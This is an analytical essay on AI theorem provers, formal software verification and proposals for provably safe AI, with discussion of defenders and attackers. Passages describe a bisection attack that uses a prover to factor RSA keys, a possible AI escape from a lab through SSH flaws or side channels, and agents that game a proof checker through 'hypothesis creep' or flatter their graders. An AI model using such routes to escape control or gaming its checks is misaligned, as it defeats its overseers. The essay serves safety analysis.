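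The first line states that 8633 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The second proves it by giving the numbers, and `norm_num`, a tactic for arithmetic, confirms the multiplication. Everyone already knew the statement was true, but the proof reveals the factors, which are the secret. A real encryption key uses a number with hundreds of digits, and it is secure only as long as nobody can find the factors.

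Alice's oracle would hide this proof, since nobody gets to read what the AI submits, but it would not protect the key from a determined user. Someone could ask whether 8633 has a factor between 2 and 50, then between 2 and 75, and so on, submitting each claim together with its opposite so that one of the two earns a 1. Each answer halves the range. If the AI could prove the right claim each time, about a thousand rounds would be enough to break an RSA key of a common size. The AI here does exactly what people ask, and the harm comes from the person who chose the questions.

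This danger was hypothetical until recently. The attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 did not affect any system in use. But on December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. However, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

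Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build general-purpose AI, released their joint statement three days later. Harmonic, Axiom and the other specialists had no part in the announcement, so this is not an example of a mathematics-only system causing trouble.

The discovery still counts against the idea that such a system would be harmless. The two companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The remedy is to move to methods based on different mathematics, because there is no programming mistake to patch. A system that knew only mathematics, and knew it well enough, could have made the same discovery and written it up as a Lean file without internet access. Harmonic's description for a 2026 event lists cryptography first among the fields where people use Aristotle. Some customers, Achim says, check their cryptographic code by asking whether two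 different inputs can ever give the same output, which an attacker would also want to know.

Tenev could fairly reply that he was talking about accidents, in which an AI does something nobody asked for, and that an attack written in Lean does nothing until somebody uses it. That is true, but it limits his argument, because constraining an AI's output helps much less against a person who reads the output and acts on it than against a system that acts on its own.

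Protecting against misuse requires limiting who may ask what, which conflicts with Harmonic's values. Achim said the company doesn't want to decide which mathematics is important, so it opened Aristotle to everyone and lets users choose. Tenev said it would be "rather dystopian" if AI laboratories kept the best systems to themselves and made all the discoveries. The case for openness is strong in graph theory, but in cryptography Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret. A company that reached mathematical superintelligence would probably have to do something similar, and so make the choices that Achim hoped to leave to mathematicians.

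### Improvement without human graders

Mathematics appeals to Harmonic largely because a prover can improve without anyone grading its work. In the Sequoia interview, Achim compared it with board games, where a system that plays against itself improves only until it reaches the best possible strategy. He said mathematics has no such limit, so he expected that Harmonic could keep adding computing power and the system would keep improving, with "no end to it". The company says it combines theorem proving with "recursive self-improvement".

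In discussions of AI risk, "recursive self-improvement" usually refers to an AI that designs a better AI, which designs a better one in turn. Harmonic's founders describe something more limited. Aristotle learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs, much as AlphaProof did, and can then attempt harder problems. People still write the training program and decide when to run it. Axiom's planned conjecturer would automate more of this cycle.

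Achim said in February 2026 that Harmonic had done "essentially zero" human grading in its two years. Its system, Aristotle, learns to reduce the computing needed for future proofs. Suppose Aristotle can solve a problem in one hour by brute force or in three with a new idea, and the idea would cut each of the next ten problems from three hours to one. All eleven problems would take 31 hours if it starts with brute force and 13 if it starts with the new idea, so a reward that takes the later problems into account favors the idea. Harmonic's researchers use their intuition to set the balance between quick solutions now and better methods later.

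The founders' own accounts give some reason to doubt that a proof checker is enough for runaway progress. Achim pointed out that Lean can check only whether a proof is correct, not whether a failed attempt was getting close or whether the system is becoming smarter. Hong sees a similar gap in conjecturing. Achim also said that many scientific problems stand in the way of fast improvement.

The things the reward does not measure matter more for safety. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) lists failures from a plasma project, including "hypothesis creep", in which a theorem gains extra assumptions, definitions that don't match the intended mathematics, and agents that avoid the hard parts of a task. An extra assumption makes a theorem easier to prove but less valuable, and the kernel still accepts the proof. Ilin wrote no code himself, but he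 had to review the key definitions and statements. He warned the agents in their instructions that the goal was an honest formalization, and that removing every `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof, was not enough.

Human understanding is missing from the reward too. Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses an OpenAI result that about 10,000 software agents produced in 88 hours. It came to 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and no one had read all of it when Gamburd wrote. A proof has traditionally certified that a theorem is true and shown other people why, and Gamburd says OpenAI delivered only the certificate. He wants mathematicians to agree that nothing counts as mathematics until a person understands it and can explain it to someone else.

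His concern is the future of mathematics, but the proposal would also limit its pace, since no result could count faster than people could absorb it. It would do little to slow AI development, because even if mathematicians decide what to accept into their subject, a company can train its next model on proofs that nobody has read.

The best safety argument for training with a proof checker is probably that it needs no human graders, though the companies seldom make this argument. A model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter them or hide its mistakes, and rewards from a kernel encourage neither. The benefit is limited to this part of the training, because a pretrained model may already have picked up such habits from human writing, and the kernel's rewards don't discourage them.

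Human graders also slow training down, and some of them notice when a model does something strange. A company that removes them trains faster with fewer people watching. Achim wants to give the system as few human assumptions as possible, and has considered mixing in reasoning systems that never learned from human work, so that Aristotle isn't tied too closely to the way people do mathematics. That may well produce better proofs, but it would also make the reasoning less familiar to anyone trying to follow it.

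People can still stop a training run whenever they like, but it is hard to know when they should. A rising number of solved problems would look like success even if the system were also becoming able to break encryption. The risk would be greater if Hong's hopes for Axiom came true. She thinks a system strong in both mathematics and code might advance the theory of deep learning and support AI researchers. If it did, the training loop would contribute to the design of AI, which is much closer to what people usually fear when they hear "recursive self-improvement". If she is also right that formal methods need less computing, governments that track AI by the size of its training runs could miss some of the most capable mathematical systems.

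### Defenders, attackers and timing

Dougherty has a related worry about software. Logical Intelligence and a few other companies want AI to build programs by searching over their logical structure. In late 2025 Dougherty doubted that this method would beat other approaches until somebody worked out how to combine it with training at very large scale. He had loose ideas about how to do that but chose not to publish them. He was concerned that the method could be as powerful as the companies believed, and he didn't think safety researchers or society were ready for it.

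Supporters of "defensive acceleration" want to speed up the technologies that protect people, assuming these will outpace those that threaten them. Dougherty works on formal methods because he thinks they can make AI safer, but he wasn't convinced that defense would get most of the benefit here. A system that excels at writing programs to a specification will write whatever the specification describes, including an attack.

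The case for the defenders is strongest in cryptography. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is already moving from older methods to post-quantum ones, which rest on newer mathematical problems, and AI can test those problems before everyone depends on them. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI can solve all the hard problems available to cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that people come to trust cryptographic systems when they survive repeated attempts to break them, and that holding back US research would not stop others from making the same discoveries.

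Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August 2026 letter that makes a broader version of this argument. Its signatories expected attacks that use AI to become more frequent and more complicated within months. They also thought AI was giving defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that had built up over years, and urged people to use this "defenders' window" while it lasted.

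So far, events in cryptography mostly support the defenders' side. Companies that wanted to fix the problem found it, told the government before the public, and had a replacement to recommend. They were partly lucky, because standards bodies had already spent years preparing new methods out of concern about quantum computers. Most other kinds of software have no tested substitute ready. It also mattered that these companies found the weakness first, and nobody can guarantee that the next one will turn up first in a laboratory that reports it.

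Even a well-run switch to a new standard can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded and can keep until an attack becomes practical.

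## Does verified software make the world safer from AI?

Unlike encryption, most software has no tested replacement, so people have to repair the programs they already run. Formal verification could help them, because one proof can rule out a whole class of flaws and AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Most safety researchers who work with formal methods accept some version of this argument. The argument doesn't depend on the AI's aims or on how narrow its abilities are.

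### Proving instead of patching

AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software. In an update on Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found 6,202 open-source software flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Security researchers, most of them from outside the company, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating.

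Mozilla used Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* treats this as alarming, because attackers can use the same models and need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Attackers had already used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system of the Monterrey area, where more than five million people live. Galois concludes that defenders will lose a race to find bugs and should prove critical components correct instead.

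That seems too pessimistic about patching. Mozilla can run the models on its own code before attackers do, and each repair leaves one fewer flaw. A better reason to want proofs is that the number of bugs repaired gives little idea of how many remain. After 423 repairs, nobody at Mozilla can be sure that an attacker won't find another. A proof can rule out all memory errors in a component, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

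Formal verification used to take too much work to be practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the work of verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, at 20 person-years. Language models are reducing that work. Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code. Reviewing the code by eye is hardly an alternative. Jason Gross of Theorem told VentureBeat that he wouldn't know how to review 60,000 lines of code.

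The argument applies to an AI that acts on its own as well as to criminals who use one. AI control is the study of how to use models safely even if they may be working against their users. A researcher in the field told Quinn Dougherty that "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and asked him to make sure that SSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant computers, wasn't broken. A model trying to escape from a laboratory would look for flaws in such programs, as a human intruder would. Dougherty adds that the prospect of superhuman AI could justify spending more to protect a power grid than ordinary attackers would warrant.

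### The implementation gap and the world gap

Dougherty distinguishes two ways for a computer system to fail. The first is that the program doesn't do what its specification says. This is the implementation gap, and a correct proof closes it. The second is that the program does exactly what its specification says, but the specification is wrong. The difference between the specification and what people need in the real world is the world gap, which no proof about the program can close.

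Suppose an ambulance dispatcher's computer has to put waiting calls in order of urgency, with 1 as the most urgent. The specification says only "the output is sorted", meaning that no number comes before a smaller one. If a program turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 1, there would be an implementation gap, and no proof could pass. But Lean accepts this program and its proof:

```
def sortCalls (calls : List Nat) : List Nat := []

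theorem sorted (calls : List Nat) :
    (sortCalls calls).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [sortCalls]
```

Suppose a specification requires only that a dispatcher's list of calls be in order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, but the dispatcher loses every call.

The specification needs another clause to keep the calls in the list, and that clause is easy to get wrong. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the clause requires only that the output be as long as the input, the program can return 0, 0, 0. If the clause requires only that the same numbers appear in both lists, the program can return 1, 3, dropping one of the two calls with urgency 3. The clause should require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which in Lean is `(sortCalls calls).Perm calls`. The only output that then satisfies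 both clauses is 1, 3, 3.

A program can meet this better specification and still be useless. It could try every order of the calls until it found a sorted one. Twenty calls have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so at a billion orders a second the search could take 77 years. An engineer could add a clause about running time, but other problems are harder to put into a specification. Someone may have typed in the wrong urgency, or a neighboring region may use 5 for its most urgent calls. An intruder could change the list after the program had sorted it.

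An attacker can also learn secrets through side channels, which are physical effects such as how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. Dougherty expects that a powerful enough AI could use them to escape a formally verified box. A specification can cover timing if its writers think to include it and have an accurate model of the chip, but they can't cover channels they don't know about.

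The faulty sorting specification is like a mistranslated theorem, because in both cases the checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. With software, though, people may rely on the result for years without rereading the specification.

### Vericoding

"Vericoding" means having AI write a program and a proof from a formal specification. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts more or less whatever the model writes. A 2025 benchmark tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 specifications in three languages:

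| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus hand much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while a model working in Lean usually has to construct more of the proof itself. The three sets of problems also differed, so the gap between 82% and 27% isn't purely due to the languages. Adding a description in ordinary language didn't notably change the results.

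These scores go out of date quickly. On the easier task of proving that an existing Dafny program meets its specification, the success rate had already risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Aristotle's strong result on the Verina benchmark was also for existing programs.

Vericoding starts from a finished specification, so even a perfect score would not address the dispatcher's problem. In VerifyThisBench, another benchmark from 2025, models had to write the specification, the program and the proof from a description in ordinary language. The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, passed less than 4% of the tasks. Current models would surely do better, but the low score suggests that the other benchmarks leave out much of the work.

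Theorem has tested AI on a larger body of connected work. In February 2026 it announced a verified translation of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on proofs about programs, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. People spent about two working days on it. The company estimated that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as long. Most of the software that attackers target is much messier than a textbook, where everything has already been carefully defined.

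### The 123-library project

The best evidence about ordinary software came in October 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Small test programs pass each input to part of a library.

Fuzzing can find a crash but can't show that none is possible. A ten-byte input has about 10^24 possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take 38 billion years. A proof can cover every value because it is based on the program's structure. Suppose a program reads a file one byte at a time. If its memory starts in a safe state, and reading any byte in a safe state always leads to another safe state, then by induction no file of any length can make it unsafe.

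Anthropic and Theorem turned the test programs into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that each of 239 test programs would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check a programmer has built into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the project took a few weeks. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs came to 180 million lines. That is roughly 750,000 lines per test program, far more than anyone would write or read by hand.

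The proofs cover the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so a compiler bug can't introduce errors after the check. They do depend on a model of the processor and of Linux, in which each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V chip. Most servers and personal computers use other chip designs. The proofs also would not cover another application that called the same library in a way none of the 239 test programs does.

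Claude found bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years, and patched them before completing some of the proofs. Those proofs apply to the repaired code, so people using the old version don't benefit until they install the patch. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The figure of 123 therefore includes only successes and can't be read as a success rate.

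Other groups are already working on chips other than RISC-V. On October 30, Leip (2026) described in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof to cover, from start to finish, how Linux runs a program compiled for x86. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. The two firms are combining frontier models with expert guidance and want to develop a method others can reuse.

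The property being proved is a bigger limitation. A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, and the dispatcher's empty-list program could easily be proved never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such flaws, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. For example, if an online shop lets a customer use the same discount code twice, nothing crashes and no memory error occurs. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. Defenders still mostly have to search for such flaws and patch them, a race that Galois expects them to lose.

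Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects to the phrase "formally verified software". He thinks people should name the properties they verified and list everything the proof assumes. When verification took years, peer reviewers could examine each project closely and researchers had reputations to protect, so readers could reasonably assume that the verified property wasn't trivial. Even then, well-known verified systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than anyone can review as closely as before. He still considers himself very optimistic about the field, and he notes that Anthropic and Theorem stated their limitations.

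### Harmonic's work on C and Verilog

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, Harmonic opened Aristotle to customers who want to check programs in C or chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. According to EconoTimes, Aristotle reads the code and suggests properties to test. It then reports which it proved, which it couldn't, and what each result assumes. For C, it can check whether a function meets its specification and whether the code contains some forms of undefined behavior, which are operations whose results the language doesn't define.

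The main evidence comes from DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. Staff at General Atomics, which runs the facility, described two exercises in a short workshop abstract. In one, Aristotle examined Verilog code already in use in an instrument that measures the plasma and found several rare errors. The staff thought finding them by hand could have taken days.

For the other exercise, Aristotle received a research paper and a 254-word prompt. It produced C code for one of the facility's calculations and a Verilog version that could run faster on a programmable chip. It then proved that the two versions always give the same result, bit for bit. This took four hours in total. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters report, describes the exercise as rebuilding part of the reactor's control software, which sounds broader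 than one calculation.

The proof shows that the Verilog code matches the C code, but not that either matches the research paper. If Aristotle translated a formula incorrectly when it wrote the C version, the Verilog version has the same mistake and the proof still holds. An engineer who knows the calculation has to check the C code against the paper, though a short C program should be easier to check than a circuit.

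Finding errors in a design already in use is the more persuasive result for safety, because someone might have run into those errors. But the abstract gives few details of them, and the workshop was mainly about fusion. The work is encouraging evidence that engineers can use the product, but weak evidence of how much safer it makes their systems.

### Missing specifications

Galois, whose essay on patching is enthusiastic about proofs, also made the best-known argument about their limits. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Galois imagines aliens who will spare humanity in return for a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. This would be extremely expensive, but experts would know how to do it because they have verified a compiler before. Then the aliens ask for a verified web browser, and nobody can begin because nobody can write down precisely what a web browser is.

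Galois ran into this with PDF, even though the format has a published standard and many working programs. Users get annoyed when a PDF reader refuses to open a damaged file, so every reader repairs faulty files, each a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not classify most of the files as clearly good or clearly bad. After several years, its formal specification matched neither what real readers do nor any agreed account of what they should do.

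Clients often can't specify what a system should do. When engineers from Galois ask whether it should allow some behavior, the usual reply is that nobody has thought about it. The essay suggests that once a good specification exists, the only obstacle to verification is that it's expensive. Cheap AI proofs would therefore let people verify every compiler and similar system fairly quickly. But because "[e]ven Claude can't tell us what to want," they would then be stuck on systems that lack good specifications.

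*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the verification firm Runtime Verification, reports much the same. It discusses an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, because writing a formal model exposes unstated assumptions, but they don't think it establishes whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing the specification and the formal model.

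Developers of these tools have found several ways around the problem. Anthropic and Theorem reused existing tests, so nobody had to write a full specification of each library. This follows a suggestion in the Galois essay, which calls a test case a limited specification that developers already find useful. One program can also serve as the specification for another, as Aristotle did with its C and Verilog versions. This works well for translating old code into a new language, but it carries over any mistakes in the original.

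Harmonic has Aristotle propose the properties itself. This could save engineers a lot of time, but a model that works out what a program should do by reading the program may mistake a bug for a requirement. If the dispatcher's program always returned an empty list, a model might suggest that behavior as a property to prove. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* therefore asks that people be able to check a specification against both their intuitions and the code. It also points out that requirements change, so a specification that was right last year may need rewriting. Dougherty calls this the elicitation problem and thinks somebody should fund an organization to work on it.

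None of this provides a specification for a whole web browser. Keles compares software to a car, with the database as the engine and the user interface as the seat. Engineers can say fairly precisely what an engine has to do, but what makes a good seat depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. He considers it hopeless to fully verify the user interface.

Security, though, may not require a complete specification. An intruder who takes over a computer through a damaged PDF usually relies on a memory error, and developers can rule out such errors without defining what a PDF is. The systems Galois considers easiest to specify are compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels (small operating-system cores such as seL4) and parsers (programs that read incoming data), and attackers care a lot about all of them. The Galois argument therefore seriously weakens the hope that AI will prove most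 software correct, but it weakens much less the narrower hope that AI will remove the flaws attackers use most.

### From mathematics to software

In 2025 Dougherty predicted that most of the mathematics companies would soon turn to software. He suspected that many of them were using mathematical results to publicize software quality products they would sell in 2026, and he offered to work out terms for a bet. One company had told him firmly that it only wanted to solve mathematical problems, but he took it to be an exception. At the start of 2026 he joked that investors would press all the mathematics companies to change direction that year.

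Harmonic has done what Dougherty expected. It began with Olympiad problems and now sells an agent that edits customers' code, along with checks for C and Verilog. Axiom's case is less clear, because it talks about trustworthy code but its largest result of 2026 was in group theory. Math Inc is still best known for formalizing mathematics. Of the three, only Harmonic has plainly moved from mathematics to software, so Dougherty's "most" was too strong, at least on his schedule. He was right about the direction, since newer companies such as Theorem and &Truth began with software.

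His more important judgment was that venture money in formal methods would not improve AI security by default. Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc, &Truth and Theorem have raised about $650 million in total, including the $6 million round that VentureBeat reported for Theorem. The two that began with software account for only $76 million. Harmonic now spends some of its money on software too, but companies have to work for paying customers. Dougherty noticed that Logical Intelligence's customers seemed to come mostly from cryptocurrency. They have good reasons to want correct code, but a safer trading system does little to stop a model from escaping or to keep a water plant running.

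The 123-library project fits his view fairly well. Many open-source libraries have no budget for verification, even when thousands of other programs depend on them. These 123 got proofs because a large AI laboratory chose to work on them with a company whose founders care about safety. The result is good news about what the technology can do, but market demand alone might not have produced it.

The companies could reasonably reply that tools Harmonic develops for paying customers may become cheap enough for volunteers to use, as many security tools have. General models could also make the companies' choices matter less, since anyone with access to a strong model can now attempt these proofs. But somebody still has to choose which software to verify and persuade people to install the result.

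*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends the lower-risk option of verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified code. Dougherty would also have AI audit software first, so that a limited budget for proofs goes to the most critical parts. He urges people who use AI to harden open-source projects to work on their own copies and send back only a few good changes, because too many poor ones would overwhelm the volunteer maintainers.

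### One layer of defense

Dougherty compares formal verification to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every protective measure has holes, but stacking several is safer because an attack has to get through all of them. He admits the comparison sounds odd coming from someone who works with mathematical proof. A single verified component may have no holes in its code, but the system around it still includes people, hardware, unverified programs and a specification that somebody wrote. This is partly why he removed the idea of a "guarantee" from his newsletter's title.

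Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants the field to try many approaches, but he has read many papers that overstate what it can achieve.

If a proof is treated as one layer of protection among several, its value depends partly on what easier measures can achieve. The Rust compiler already prevents memory errors in safe Rust code, so the 123-library approach is most valuable for older code that nobody is going to rewrite. Dougherty repeats an engineers' rule of thumb that testing a program's general properties on many generated inputs gives 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. Theorem's method, called fractional proof decomposition, combines such testing with proof. With ordinary random testing, a bug that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as much computing to find. Theorem reports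 that the computing its method needs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so each thousandfold increase in rarity adds about the same amount. Dougherty found the company too coy about the details, though private demonstrations impressed him.

A proof is worth the extra work where one remaining flaw could be disastrous and an attacker has the patience to look for it. A possibly hostile AI is the clearest example of such an attacker, so the software that confines it is an obvious candidate for verification. In early 2026 Dougherty praised the muInference project, which runs an AI model on seL4 with very little other software around it. Years of proof work support seL4's ability to keep programs apart, but those proofs don't cover what happens inside the model.

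## Could these tools help prove that an AI system is safe?

Software such as seL4 can help confine an AI model. A more ambitious research program, which its advocates call guaranteed safe AI, aims to prove that an AI system as a whole won't do serious harm. Strong provers would matter more here than anywhere else in AI safety, because the proofs would be far too long for people to write.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

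In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro observe that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do anything provably impossible, so people could still rely on a proof even if an AI outmatched them in every other way. They consider training a model to behave well inadequate, because if training only weakens a bad behavior, some prompt can bring it back.

They also argue that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. A computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

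A finite machine that is safe always has a proof of its safety, since in principle one could check every state it can reach. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory could have more reachable states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A safe system may therefore have no proof that anyone could ever find or check.

Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to check safety proofs. A chip would run a program only if the program came with a valid proof that it met the chip's specification. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Data-center chips would not run the design program, DNA synthesizers would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. Society would agree on the safety standards, much as it does for new drugs, and the hardware would enforce them.

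Under their plan, most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they admit is controversial. AI would discover an algorithm, people would specify what the program must do, and AI would then write ordinary code and prove that it met the specification. In 2023 they thought writing the code and the proof were the hard steps. AI has since become much better at both, and writing the specification, the step they reserved for people, now looks harder.

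### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the research program and stated it more carefully. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Christian Szegedy, who later became chief scientist of Morph Labs. The paper lists Szegedy's 2020 proposal on autoformalization among the central examples of the approach, so the research program and the companies partly share an origin.

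A guarantee has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI decides each hour how much water to release from a reservoir that overflows above 100 units, and at most 10 units flow in per hour. A guarantee could look like this:

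```
theorem no_overflow (level inflow release : ℤ)
    (weather : inflow ≤ 10) (rule : level - 90 ≤ release) :
    level + inflow - release ≤ 100 := by omega
```

The world model is the assumption `weather`, together with the sum that gives the new water level. The specification is that this level stays at or below 100. The AI's decision has to satisfy the condition `rule`. For example, when the level is 97, the AI must release at least 7 units. A simple program can test each decision against the rule, so nobody has to look inside the AI.

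If a storm brings 15 units of water in an hour, more than the 10 the theorem assumes, the theorem is still true but the reservoir may overflow. The specification also covers only the reservoir, so the AI could satisfy it by releasing all the water at once and flooding the town downstream. The companies' tools could supply the proof, but they couldn't decide which harms to rule out or supply the figure of 10, which has to come from measuring rivers.

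Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases that two candidate specifications would treat differently, such as a sudden release of water. Someone still has to choose between the candidates, and the paper says society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation.

The paper also contains probably the best safety argument for a specialist prover. Verification takes scarce expertise, so the program needs AI to do much of the work, but a very capable AI might itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add formal facts to a library. It would learn mathematics and computer science but little else about the world, which they think would restrict its potential to seek power. This argument is stronger than Vlad Tenev's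 because it relies on limiting what the system learns as well as what it can output. Harmonic's Aristotle no longer fits this description, because it talks to users in English and edits customers' code.

### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would be a more direct guarantee. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls weights completely intractable to reason about. Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He also warns against treating weights as exact real numbers, because computers round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 gives 10^16. He thinks a proof that ignores rounding reaches irrelevant conclusions.

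The size of a trained network is a weaker objection to proving it safe than it used to be, since Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries ran to 180 million lines. But a proof about software can follow the loops and functions that programmers wrote. Nobody designed the structure inside a trained network, so a prover has to find that structure or work without it.

Jason Gross, who later co-founded Theorem, led an experiment on how much such structure helps. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), he and his colleagues studied a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) that had one layer and one task, picking the largest of K numbers. They wanted to prove a lower limit on how often it was right.

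The obvious way to prove how accurate a network is would be to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This is manageable when each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, which makes about 17 million possible inputs, but with ten numbers there are more than a billion billion.

An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to, one can calculate how strongly it favors the larger number in each pair and how reliably it copies each number. Together, these results cover every input, and there are only 4,096 pairs to consider. In the experiment, more understanding led to more efficient proofs, and the tightness of the limit was a measure of how faithful the explanation was.

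The trouble came from the many small, patternless irregularities in a trained network, which the explanations left out. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing toward the wrong answer at once. If 100 irregularities each add or subtract 1 at random, most cancel and the total is typically around 10, but a proof must allow for 100. These allowances compound from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. Such guarantees could be useful for ordinary reliability, but much less so against an attacker searching for the worst case.

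Quinn Dougherty considers the experiment close to a negative result. He credits it with closing important gaps, and calls it the last shot at formally verifying neural networks in time to matter, but he objects to how much computation the proofs require. Even for this toy problem, that amount grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each piece of input. At a cubic rate, a network 100 times wider would need a million times as much computation, even without more layers or a harder task. Dougherty now considers applying formal methods to a trained network a nonstarter.

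He is extrapolating from a small experiment, but his conclusion seems right for large language models. It isn't clear that better provers would change it. The proofs were numerical calculations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and did not use Lean. A stronger prover might find a shorter argument, but if the irregularities have no pattern, a shorter one may not exist.

Later work has mostly found another use for the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers and presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of a network. Researchers turn each explanation into a proof, then check how tight the limit is and how much computing the proof takes. This is valuable for interpretability research, but proofs about large models still take too much computing to be practical.

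Small networks that control machines are more promising. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research program, recommends "neural certificates" for them. Suppose a network controls the temperature of a tank, and each minute it at least halves the distance from the target. The square of that distance serves as the certificate. It falls by at least three quarters every minute, which proves that the temperature never drifts away. For a complicated system, another network can learn a suitable certificate, and a checker only has to confirm that its value always falls. This works because the goal is as definite as a temperature, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a chatbot is deceiving someone.

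### Extracting what a network knows

In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to learn new algorithms, then having AI extract that knowledge into formally verified software. The networks themselves would not be deployed, so nobody would need to prove anything about them. If Yoshua Bengio invented a better algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, he says, nobody would put Bengio on board to steer. Bengio would write the algorithm down and other people would verify it. Tegmark notes that cats can't code and that people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code, and he conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence.

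AI provers have a more important role in his proposal than in any of the other plans, but the proposal doesn't endorse the specialist companies. He doesn't discuss Harmonic or its competitors in the talk, and the vericoding success rates he cites as evidence of progress came from off-the-shelf language models.

Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favor of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for generally capable AI. He doubts that explicit code can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some tasks would still need neural networks, and somebody would have to deal with their risks. *Provably safe systems*, however, argues that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as well.

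The reply is plausible for rocket guidance but less so for translating a novel or recognizing a pedestrian, where what the network has learned may consist of millions of small associations. Code that spelled them all out could be as hard to understand as the network, and proving that code recognizes pedestrians correctly would require a formal definition of a pedestrian.

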